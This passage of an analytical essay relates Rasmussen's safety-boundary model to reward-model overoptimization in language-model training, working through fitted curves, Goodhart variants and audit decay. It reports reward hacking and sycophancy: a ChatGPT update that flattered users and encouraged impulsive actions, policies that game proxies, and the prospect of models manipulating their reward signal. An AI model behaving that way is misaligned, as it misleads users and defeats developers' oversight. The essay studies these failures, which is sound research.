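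The KL penalty counteracts this gradient, as safety campaigns in Rasmussen's model counteract the pressures of cost and effort. But a campaign draws attention to the boundary, whereas the penalty pulls the policy toward its starting point regardless of where the boundary is. A developer can set the penalty so low that the policy settles well past the turning point.

The first part of the curve is a more serious mismatch. Until the turning point, optimization makes the policy better at what people want, as measured by the gold reward. In Rasmussen's diagram, efficiency improves as behaviour approaches the boundary, but the safety margin shrinks throughout. The gold reward is a single quantity that rises and then falls. The movement along the curve resembles migration, but the gold reward does not measure how much margin is left.

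### A steering signal without a warning

The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked, so a developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning. The optimization itself is still working. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the model "genuinely improves at the proxy objective" while that objective diverges from the true goal.

The organizations Rasmussen described lacked a warning for a different reason. The airline's measure of time and money saved was accurate, but it didn't cover wear on the screw assembly. A reward model's score is supposed to cover everything that matters about an answer, but it predicts quality wrongly past the turning point. A better reward model would make better predictions, but the airline would not have learned about the wear from more accurate accounts.

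The two problems can occur together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a reward function tends to absorb many risky scenarios without anyone stating what they are or how to guard against them. The score may leave out a hazard that the labellers never considered, just as the airline's accounts left out the wear.

### Normal operation

The training algorithm makes the same kind of update just before the turning point as just after it. No component fails, and Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model. This fits Rasmussen's argument, based on court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrügge and Chernobyl, that these major accidents resulted from migration rather than from independent failures that happened to coincide.

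Nothing on the curve corresponds to an accident. In Rasmussen's account, a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour finally triggers the accident. The gold reward, averaged over many prompts, declines smoothly after its peak. No single output causes the decline, and the policy can keep answering questions indefinitely.

### Many actors with interacting limits

Rasmussen's boundary moves when other people change what they do. For example, heavier trucks reduced the number of passengers the Herald of Free Enterprise could safely carry. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm optimizes one policy against a frozen reward model, so no one else's actions can move the boundary.

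Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, came closer by using two rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a substitute for true quality.

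When the researchers optimized either reward alone, this average rose and then fell, so each reward had its own turning point. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together, and its highest point was not at the combination of the two separate turning points. A developer who found a safe level for each reward separately and then combined them would therefore aim for the wrong pair of scores.

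The result only partly supports Rasmussen's idea that one limit can depend on what is happening elsewhere. The highest point is a prediction from the fitted surface, and none of the single-reward runs reached it. The two rewards were also fixed functions, whereas the shipyard, the truck companies and the ferry's managers were adapting to their own pressures.

A closer match is an update to GPT-4o, a model people were using in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment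 was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Several changes, each reasonable on its own, had weakened a safeguard, and the measures OpenAI used to decide on the launch did not show it. This resembles the Herald much more closely than a single training run does. But OpenAI published no curve for it, so the case that best fits Rasmussen's description lacks the measurements that make overoptimization curves attractive.

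### Defences that weaken

The standard experiments also lack defence in depth. They use a single, fixed reward model, so no protection can decay behind the others. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied how a safeguard can deteriorate through ordinary maintenance, but did not measure overoptimization curves.

They considered tasks in which an output has to meet two requirements, with a separate checker for one of them. In one experiment a policy solved mathematics problems and had to present its answers in a set format, which the checker tested. Suppose that developers audit this checker by how often it scores a fully successful output above a failed one. Some failures have the wrong format, and a good checker ranks those lower. Others have the right format but the wrong answer, and even a perfect format checker can't tell them from successes, so it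 gets half of those comparisons right by chance. If q is the share of failures with the right format, a perfect checker's audit score is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns the format, almost all its remaining failures are wrong answers in the right format. In the experiment, the share of such failures, q, rose from 0.16 to 0.96. That rise would lower a perfect format checker's score from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The real checker's score fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although it still ranked successes above wrongly formatted answers 99.5 per cent of the time.

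Developers who trust the audit would conclude that the checker had degraded and retrain it on the policy's current outputs, which contain hardly any of the failures it is meant to catch. In an experiment on the ECG benchmark, retraining on whether the whole task had succeeded made the checker worse at checking its own requirement in every paired comparison, and more outputs that broke the constraints got through. Correct labels are not enough to prevent this. In a test on text labelled for emotions, a checker retrained with correct labels for its own requirement scored only 0.545 when eight relevant failures remained. Deliberately keeping such failures in the training data prevented the damage in the ECG experiment.

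The damage can stay hidden while the policy rarely makes the mistakes in question, then appear when developers change the model or users change their requests. Rasmussen's layered defences degenerate unseen in much the same way, but here a mistaken audit weakens the checker, without any pressure to save money. Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any existing system runs this exact cycle of auditing and retraining, and they examined one safeguard at a time rather than several layers.

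### Whether the movement can be undone

In Rasmussen's model, accidents depend on the crossing being irreversible, but a developer can save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and go back to one after the gold reward has fallen. With best-of-n, the developer only has to choose a smaller n.

Movement along the curve is easy to reverse by restoring a saved copy of the policy, but often difficult to reverse by further training. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs after prolonged optimization. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

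Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the policy's outputs have already caused. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on Friday 25 April 2025 and recognized the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. By then, users had spent several days with a model that could encourage impulsive decisions. Overoptimization experiments score outputs that nobody acts on, so they leave out the consequences that can make crossing the boundary of safe performance irreversible.

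### The objection that this is only Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues present overoptimization as an example of Goodhart's law, so one could object that "migration" is just another name for it. For a single training run, this objection is largely right, since one would expect a curve of this shape from Goodhart's law alone.

Rasmussen's model would add something if its other claims also held for AI development, such as the claim that a limit depends on the state of other safeguards. The curves of Gao and colleagues don't test this dependence or whether safeguards decay. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a simple version of the dependence with two rewards, and Cieślak and Łubiński showed that a safeguard can decay through routine upkeep.

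Rasmussen's model, unlike Goodhart's law, also gives reason to expect that people will use up extra safety margin, as drivers did with anti-lock brakes. A larger reward model lets a policy improve for longer before its gold reward peaks, but competing developers might respond by optimizing harder and end up as close to the peak as before. Rasmussen also warned that a wider margin can make a system less safe if control is then lost more abruptly. The curves are mildly reassuring on this point, since policies trained against larger reward models also lost less gold reward after the peak.

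No overoptimization experiment has tested whether developers would use up the margin, because the researchers decided how far to optimize and went past the peak on purpose. To test this, researchers would have to give development teams reward models of different quality, put the teams under realistic cost and time pressure, and record where they chose to stop. In some simulations based on Rasmussen's model, organizations under pressure drift as he described, but these results follow from his assumptions and don't show how AI developers behave.

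## Which point on the curve could be the boundary

Rasmussen's boundary separates acceptable work from unacceptable work. It could be drawn at several points on an overoptimization curve, which has no such line of its own. Researchers have used three of the following points to define reward hacking, and Rasmussen's own wording suggests placing the boundary at the acceptability limit.

- The **parting point** is where the proxy and gold rewards first separate.
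- The **turning point** is where the gold reward is highest.
- The **acceptability limit** is where the gold reward falls below a level that someone has stated in advance.
- The **break-even point** is where the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value, so that optimization has gained nothing.

### Where the proxy and gold rewards part

A widening gap between the proxy and gold rewards is a natural warning sign. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it reward hacking when the gap grows and neither the gold reward nor the actual outcome keeps up with the proxy. They studied a policy that controls a robot arm. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors picked one. An accurate simulator then scored the chosen sequence to give the gold reward.

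The gap grew with the number of candidates, but the robot's average performance over all 60 tasks still improved slightly. It completed the task without breaking a safety constraint in 43.8 per cent of attempts with one candidate and 47.0 per cent with 75. When the accurate simulator was used to choose, the figure was 49.8 per cent, so the errors removed about half of the possible improvement.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the size of the gap also depends on how the two rewards are scaled. Adding 5 to every proxy score widens the gap by 5 without changing how the proxy ranks the answers. Wahi suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimization, which removes a constant error but not a difference in units. If every proxy score were twice the gold score, the gap would widen as the answers improved, even though the proxy ranked every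 answer correctly.

Gao and colleagues set both rewards to zero for the starting policy and rescaled the proxy to match the gold model's confidence. On their plots, the proxy reward rises faster than the gold reward from the start, so the curves diverge at the starting policy. A boundary there would rule out all optimization, including the part that improves answers.

A gap can also open without any change in quality. Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised a language model's instructions, with another model as the judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was the actual task, stayed the same. The developers then had good reason to distrust the judge, but the work was as acceptable as before.

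### The turning point

The most common choice is the peak of the true-reward curve. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, which begins at the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the peak the "hacking threshold" in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

Its position follows from the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their experiments. At the peak, a small increase in distance neither raises nor lowers the gold reward, so the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n:

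R = αd − βd²

slope = α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β

Putting this distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = α²/2β − α²/4β = α²/4β

Gao and colleagues label their plot of predicted maximum rewards with α/2β, but that expression gives the peak's distance, not its height.

For reinforcement learning, the slope has an extra term because ln d also changes with distance:

R = αd − βd ln d

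slope = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

The height of this peak is β times its distance. The distance is sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β rises from 2.5 to 3, the peak moves from a distance of 4.5 to 7.4, or from 20 to 55 nats of KL divergence.

Not every curve has a peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, the true reward is lowest at the turning point.

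Even where the curve has a peak, the peak is an odd boundary for acceptable performance. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as the ideal setting for the method, and a policy just beyond it is still nearly as good. A policy at the peak can also be unacceptable. In one of the robot tasks, placing a frying pan, Khattar and colleagues found that the robot almost never succeeded when the faulty simulator made the choice, however many candidates it had. With the accurate simulator, the success rate reached 100 per cent. The faulty simulator has a best setting, but the robot's performance there would still be unacceptable.

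### The break-even point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold of true reward, because optimizing a proxy may produce mediocre outputs that they would not necessarily call hacking. They found little earlier work on where to put the threshold and chose the true reward of the starting policy. If optimization lowers true reward below that level, the system's designer may be better off using the starting policy.

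One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars try to improve the flow among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was −2,280 under a policy modelled on ordinary human driving and −57,380 after training on the proxy. In a language-model experiment with a large reward model as the gold standard, the starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best penalized policy reached 16.94.

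Other researchers have used this threshold, for example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). The second paper proves a lower bound on how much a policy improves on its starting point. Such a guarantee is possible because the threshold is a specific policy rather than a judgement about what is good enough.

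On the fitted curves, the break-even point is where the expression in brackets reaches zero:

Best-of-n: α − βd = 0, so d = α/β

Reinforcement learning: α − β ln d = 0, so d = exp(α/β)

For best-of-n, the true reward falls back to its starting value at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence because KL divergence is the square of distance. For reinforcement learning, this happens at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. These ratios do not depend on α or β.

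The break-even point is a weak boundary because it depends on where the policy started. Gao and colleagues' policy with 6 billion parameters began with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion. Two policies could therefore give equally good answers even though optimization had improved one and worsened the other. A user who sees only the answers would have no reason to accept one policy and reject the other.

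The threshold also doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, the starting policy had a true reward of −72,600. Policies trained with the usual KL penalty had a median of −73,400, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs, while policies trained without a penalty had a median of −599,000. Both medians fall below the threshold, but only the policies trained without a penalty did serious damage.

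### A stated level of acceptable performance

Rasmussen wrote of acceptable performance, which is a level and not a maximum. In his account, people outside the work often set that level. Legislation limits the conditions people may have to work in. Society accepts the safety barriers of a new chemical or nuclear plant only after a risk analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The assumptions of that analysis then become requirements for running the plant. A mature society also tolerates more frequent accidents when they are small.

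He drew on two earlier ideas that make the same distinction. Rigby, who studied human reliability in the manufacture of nuclear weapons, defined an error as an action that "exceeds some limit of acceptability", so nobody can identify an error until someone has specified the limit. Herbert Simon and other students of organizations found that decision makers settle for an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. Such an organization can work far from its best and still be well inside the boundary.

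The acceptability limit is therefore the closest match to Rasmussen's boundary. If a developer requires only that the policy be no worse than before, the limit is the break-even point. A developer could instead require that people prefer the policy's summaries to human-written ones at least half the time, which would put the limit at a different level on the same curve.

The match with Rasmussen's boundary is imperfect if the required level is higher than the starting policy's quality. Rasmussen's organizations start inside the boundary and drift toward it, whereas this policy starts outside the acceptable range, enters it as the gold reward rises and leaves it again as the reward falls. The policy therefore crosses the required level twice, and only the second crossing resembles Rasmussen's boundary. A policy that is already good enough before optimization is a closer parallel.

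The other flaw is that Rasmussen sometimes meant a physical limit, as when he wrote of a "loss-of-control boundary". For example, a ship that has lost its stability will capsize whatever level of risk a regulator considers acceptable. The fitted curves have no such limit, although *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports critical thresholds at which the true reward dropped rapidly in four of nine simulated settings.

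### A worked example

Take the invented best-of-n coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is at

d = 1 / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5

with a gain of

R = 1² / (4 × 0.2) = 1.25

A distance of 2.5 is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and reaching it takes about 1,400 outputs per prompt. Gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. If the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores 1.25 units above their average beats about 89 per cent of that policy's answers.

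Now suppose that the developer needs a gain of at least 0.8, enough to beat about 79 per cent of the starting policy's answers. The curve is at that level where

d − 0.2d² = 0.8

which has the solutions d = 1 and d = 4. The developer reaches the required quality with six or seven outputs per prompt and keeps it until a distance of 4, or 16 nats, far beyond the peak at 6.25. The gain is all gone at a distance of 5, or 25 nats.

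The far limit moves when the developer chooses a different level:

| Least acceptable gain | Acceptable distances | KL divergence at the far limit (nats) | Outputs per prompt at the far limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.5 only | 6.25 | 1,400 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 9.0 | 22,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 to 3.6 | 13.1 | 1.3 million |
| 0.8 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 16.0 | 24 million |
| 0 | 0 to 5.0 | 25.0 | 200 billion |

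If the developer needs 1.3, no amount of optimization is acceptable, because the curve never gets that high.

With these coefficients, a developer using best-of-n would run out of computing power or time long before crossing the limit at 0.8. The lower rows of the table also extrapolate the formula past about 10 nats, where the range tested by Gao and colleagues ended.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much farther. With its invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 at a distance of 4.5, or 20 nats. It drops below 0.8 at a distance of about 10, or 99 nats, and reaches zero at 148 nats. Movements this large are possible, since one of the summarization policies that human labellers judged had moved about 250 nats from its start. A developer is therefore much more likely to cross an acceptability limit by training a policy than by sampling from it.

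### Why the peak is flat

In the best-of-n example, the gain peaks at 1.25 with 1,400 outputs. It is 4 per cent lower, at 1.2, both at a distance of 2, which takes about 150 outputs, and at a distance of 3, which takes 22,000. Any number of outputs between 150 and 22,000 therefore gives almost the same quality.

Every curve of this shape has a flat top, whatever its coefficients. Let u be the distance divided by the distance of the peak, so that u = 1 at the peak and u = 1.2 at a point 20 per cent farther out. The fitted formulas then become

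Best-of-n: R / peak gain = 1 − (u − 1)²

Reinforcement learning: R / peak gain = u (1 − ln u)

For best-of-n, the loss grows with the square of the overshoot, so overshooting the peak by a small fraction causes very little loss. For reinforcement learning, the loss close to the peak is about half as large.

| Distance beyond the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain lost, best-of-n | Gain lost, reinforcement learning |
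|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.4 times | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 25% | 11% |
| 100% | 4 times | 100% | 39% |

A small overshoot therefore causes little loss, and nothing sudden happens at the peak. But the losses accelerate beyond it. In best-of-n, the loss over the second half of the distance from the peak to the break-even point is three times the loss over the first half.

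The flat top also makes the peak hard to locate. In the best-of-n example, an error of 0.05 in the measured gold reward could put the apparent peak almost anywhere between distances of 2 and 3. At a distance of 4, the curve is falling by 0.6 per unit of distance, so the same error would move the limit set at a gold reward of 0.8 by less than 0.1. An experimenter with measurements that far out can locate this limit much more precisely than the peak, but only after choosing the reward level.

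The peak could still serve as Rasmussen's perceived boundary, a line set inside the real one to leave a margin for error. In the example, a developer who aims for the peak and overshoots by a fifth is still a full unit of distance short of the limit for a required gain of 0.8. Stopping at the peak would also sacrifice only proxy reward, whereas an airline that greases its aircraft more often pays for the extra safety. The margin shrinks as the required gain approaches the height of the peak, and it disappears at 1.25.

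All these positions also depend on the formula. Aouad and colleagues propose a different law for the largest gain that a given number of comparisons can support. This gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence at first, then levels off at a height set by the number of comparisons. The law describes the best attainable result, so the gold reward of a real policy trained on a flawed proxy may still decline. But if a policy's gold reward did level off at 1.25 instead of falling, the curve would have no break-even point, and a developer who needed 0.8 could keep optimizing without reaching a far limit.

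## Why true quality turns down, and when it does not

Whether optimization can go too far depends on why the proxy is wrong. Some errors make a reward model overstate the gains from optimization without ever making the answers worse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail once people optimize it. In the regressional kind, the measure is the goal plus some noise, and optimization selects partly for the noise. In the extremal kind, optimization reaches extreme cases, where the measure relates to the goal differently than it does in ordinary cases. In the causal kind, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure need not raise the goal. In the adversarial kind, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, adversaries try to game the measure.

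### Selection on noise

Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise unrelated to quality. A high score then comes partly from a good answer and partly from luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best player.

Gao and colleagues worked out how much of a high score is real. Let X be the gold reward, Z the noise and s the proxy score, so that s = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then

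expected X = mean of X + (s − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the gold reward and the noise both have mean zero and have equal variances, the expected gold reward is half the proxy score, so an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1. This is because when the two have the same distribution and only their sum is known, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other. If the noise had three times the variance of the gold reward, the expected gold reward would be only a quarter of the proxy score.

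The next table applies this to best-of-n, with a variance of 1 for both the gold reward and the noise. It uses the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between the two rewards keeps widening, but the gold reward never falls. A developer who trusted the proxy would be disappointed by the size of the improvement but would have had no reason to stop earlier. Khalaf and colleagues compare this disappointment to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount it. Here the developer would halve every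 predicted gain.

Noise of this kind therefore cannot make quality rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for noise of any shape, if the noise stays within a narrow range. The gold reward fell in their experiments, so they conclude that either the noise broke these assumptions or something else caused the fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise with a heavier tail than the gold reward can make quality fall, but Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure.

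### Scores outside the training data

Their example is answer length. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, but labellers compared only answers of up to 200 words. The longer answer was better in all those comparisons, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the reward model's score keeps rising beyond 200 words at the same rate as between 100 and 200.

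| Length (words) | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 400 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

The reward model would judge every fresh comparison from the same source correctly, so testing it on them would not reveal the fault. The fault appears only when optimization makes answers longer than 300 words. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments with the same setup, optimized policies produced very long answers when short ones would have been better.

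In Gao and colleagues' version of the example, extra length stops helping at some point, so the true-quality curve would level off but not turn down. The curve turns down only if the extra length does harm, as it does in the version used here, or displaces something valuable. Gao and colleagues point to a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. Under certain conditions, optimizing such a proxy by any method leads to an unlimited loss.

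*Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger, which makes it much more like Rasmussen's hidden boundary than noise is. A developer can estimate the noise from ordinary answers but can't use them to learn what happens at 600 words.

### Rare answers that become common

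A proxy's mistakes don't have to lie beyond anything the starting policy would produce. The policy may already make the overrated answers, but so rarely that they hardly affect its average quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models this by treating the reward as a weighted mixture of true quality q and a spurious feature s:

r = w q + (1 − w) s

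The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r / penalty strength). Weakening the penalty therefore increases the advantage of the answers with the highest r, even if their high r comes from s.

An invented example with w = 0.6 has three kinds of answer. Dull answers have q = 0 and s = 0, so r = 0. Good answers have q = 1 and s = 0, so r = 0.6. Flattering but useless answers have q = 0 and s = 2, so r = 0.8. At the start, 70 per cent of answers are dull, 29 per cent are good and 1 per cent are flattering.

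| Penalty strength | Good answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 29% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 65% |

At first, optimization mostly replaces dull answers with good ones, because good answers are 29 times as common as flattering ones. Once the dull answers are almost gone, further optimization can raise the proxy reward only by replacing good answers with flattering ones. The reward model's scores for each answer stay the same throughout, but the gap between its scores for flattering and good answers matters much more at this later stage.

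### Misleading correlations and manipulation

Length can also mislead a reward model through causal failure, although extra length does no harm in this case. If well-informed writers tend to produce answers that are both longer and better, length predicts quality in the training comparisons, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look much like noise in their experiments, with gold reward rising by less than the proxy predicts.

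Adversarial failure would occur if a policy actively manipulated its proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this, but they suggest that in more capable models it could cause phase changes, abrupt shifts that break the trends they measured. Models in 2026 are far more capable than theirs. If a developer fits a curve to a policy that merely drifts toward overrated answers, they have no grounds for using it to predict where true quality will peak for a policy that manipulates the proxy.

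### What the fitted coefficients may mean

Gao and colleagues connect these mechanisms to α and β, the coefficients in their formulas for gold reward. If the proxy reward differed from the gold reward only by noise, both would rise in proportion to the distance d, with the gold reward rising more slowly. The proxy reward does rise roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional failure. They attribute β, which bends the gold reward curve downward, mostly to extremal failure.

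With the invented best-of-n coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at a distance of d = 2.5, where it has risen by 1.25. If the proxy reward rises by 1.5 per unit of distance, it has risen by 3.75 at that point. With noise alone, the gold reward would have risen by 2.5. On this interpretation, noise and extremal failure each account for 1.25 of the gap between the proxy and gold gains, but only extremal failure makes the gold reward turn down.

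This interpretation makes two other results easier to understand. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew, which they take to mean that larger reward models hold up better on unfamiliar answers. They also calculated the effect of repeated rounds of training, each with a new reward model, and predicted that the extra rounds would reduce the loss associated with β but not the loss associated with α.

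However, nobody has measured the two kinds of failure separately, and the proxy reward is not exactly proportional to distance. The reinforcement learning formula also contains ln d, which makes its coefficients harder to interpret because they depend on the unit of distance. Measuring KL divergence in bits rather than nats would raise the ratio of α to β by 0.18, even with the same policy and reward model, so α cannot be a pure measure of noise in reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, a change of unit only rescales each coefficient, so the interpretation is safer there.

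### A path that bends

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline geometrically. They consider tasks with a finite number of states (situations) and actions, such as moving around a grid. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight.

A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each state multiplied by the reward for doing so. Moving these frequencies in a straight line therefore changes any expected reward at a constant rate, and each reward function has one direction in which its expected reward increases fastest. The frequencies can't be negative, and a policy can act only in states that it reaches, so the possible frequencies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces,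 whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

The simplest interesting case has one state and three actions, which makes the polytope a triangle. Imagine a single question with three possible answers.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives answers A, B and C equally often has a proxy reward of 0.60 and a true reward of 0.43. The quickest way to raise the proxy reward is to change each answer's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below the average. A and B become more common, A twice as fast as B, and C becomes rarer. When C's probability reaches zero, the policy gives A 56 per cent of the time and B 44 per cent, and its proxy reward has risen to 0.91 and its true reward to 0.61.

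At this point the policy has reached an edge of the triangle, and its path has to bend. C's probability can't go below zero, so the only way to raise the proxy reward further is to replace B with A. As this happens, the proxy reward rises to 1.00, but the true reward falls to 0.30.

Whether the true reward falls after the policy reaches a face depends on the angles between the proxy, the true reward and the face. If A and B swapped true rewards, the policy would follow the same path, but its true reward would rise all the way to 1. When the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward always rises until the path first meets a face. It can then fall along that face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 54 and 11 degrees, so the true reward can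 fall.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward rises less and less steeply along such a path. Each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction and makes the next stretch more likely to lower the true reward. Declines are therefore more likely late in optimization, and less likely when the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction.

The faces of the polytope limit what is possible, not what is safe, so they differ from the boundary of acceptable performance in Rasmussen's diagram. An organization can cross Rasmussen's boundary and have an accident, but no policy can cross a face, because it would have to give some answer less than 0 per cent of the time. A face also does not separate good policies from bad ones. In the example, the best policy, which always answers B, lies on the same edge as the much worse policy that always answers A.

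The example also has a sharp peak, while the fitted curves have flat tops. Language models give every possible output a nonzero probability, so they never quite reach a face. Their paths bend gradually as poor outputs become rare, which rounds off the peak.

### How often quality falls

Karwowski and colleagues sampled many small tasks to estimate how common such declines are. The tasks were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff to avoid, and branching trees or random networks of up to 512 states. For each task they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

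With an imperfect proxy, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 cases. The declines were less severe when the policy gave more weight to immediate rewards than to later ones.

The figure is not an estimate for language models. The proxies were random mixtures, whereas a reward model's errors come from what it learned and failed to learn. Optimization also started from a policy that acted at random, which left a lot of room for easy improvement. A language model has usually been trained to imitate good answers before it is optimized against a reward model, so it may have fewer easy gains left.

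### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues derive their result, that the true reward changes direction at most once, from how a method selects among sampled outputs. They describe each output by its proxy rank u, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower on the proxy, which ranges from 0 to 1. Best-of-n selects the highest-ranked of n outputs, and the average rank of that output is n/(n + 1), or 0.5 for one output, 0.8 for four and 0.99 for a hundred.

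Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs with rank u. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then

f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the selected output's rank. It is uniform for n = 1 and concentrates near u = 1 as n grows.

The theorem covers any selection method that always moves probability toward higher-ranked outputs as pressure increases. The ratio of an output's new probability to its old one must increase with rank. The rate at which the logarithm of the probability changes with pressure must also be continuous and increase with rank. Best-of-n meets both conditions if no two outputs tie. The true reward must be bounded and nonnegative, and a developer can make a bounded reward nonnegative by adding a constant.

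These conditions are not quite enough to rule out a second turning point. A counterexample is

r(u) = u − 1.02u⁵ + 0.47u²¹

which stays between 0 and 1 and so meets every condition. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), which gives

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − 1.02n/(n + 5) + 0.47n/(n + 21)

| Outputs drawn (n) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.351 |
| 3 | 0.426 |
| 20 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.407 |
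| 1,000 | 0.444 |

The true reward peaks at n = 3, falls until n = 20, and then climbs past its earlier peak. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the optimization pressure. The conclusion still holds for best-of-n if true quality, r(u), changes direction at most once as one moves up the proxy's ranking.

A real reward model's errors may not be so simple. True quality could peak, fall, and later reach a higher peak, much as the answers to the riddle about holes got worse and then better as the number of samples grew. Averages over many prompts are smoother, and the published experimental curves mostly show a single peak, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

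### Four shapes of curve

If the true-reward curve changes direction at most once, it has four possible shapes. Each column of the next table shows one, with a simple formula for true reward as a function of proxy rank.

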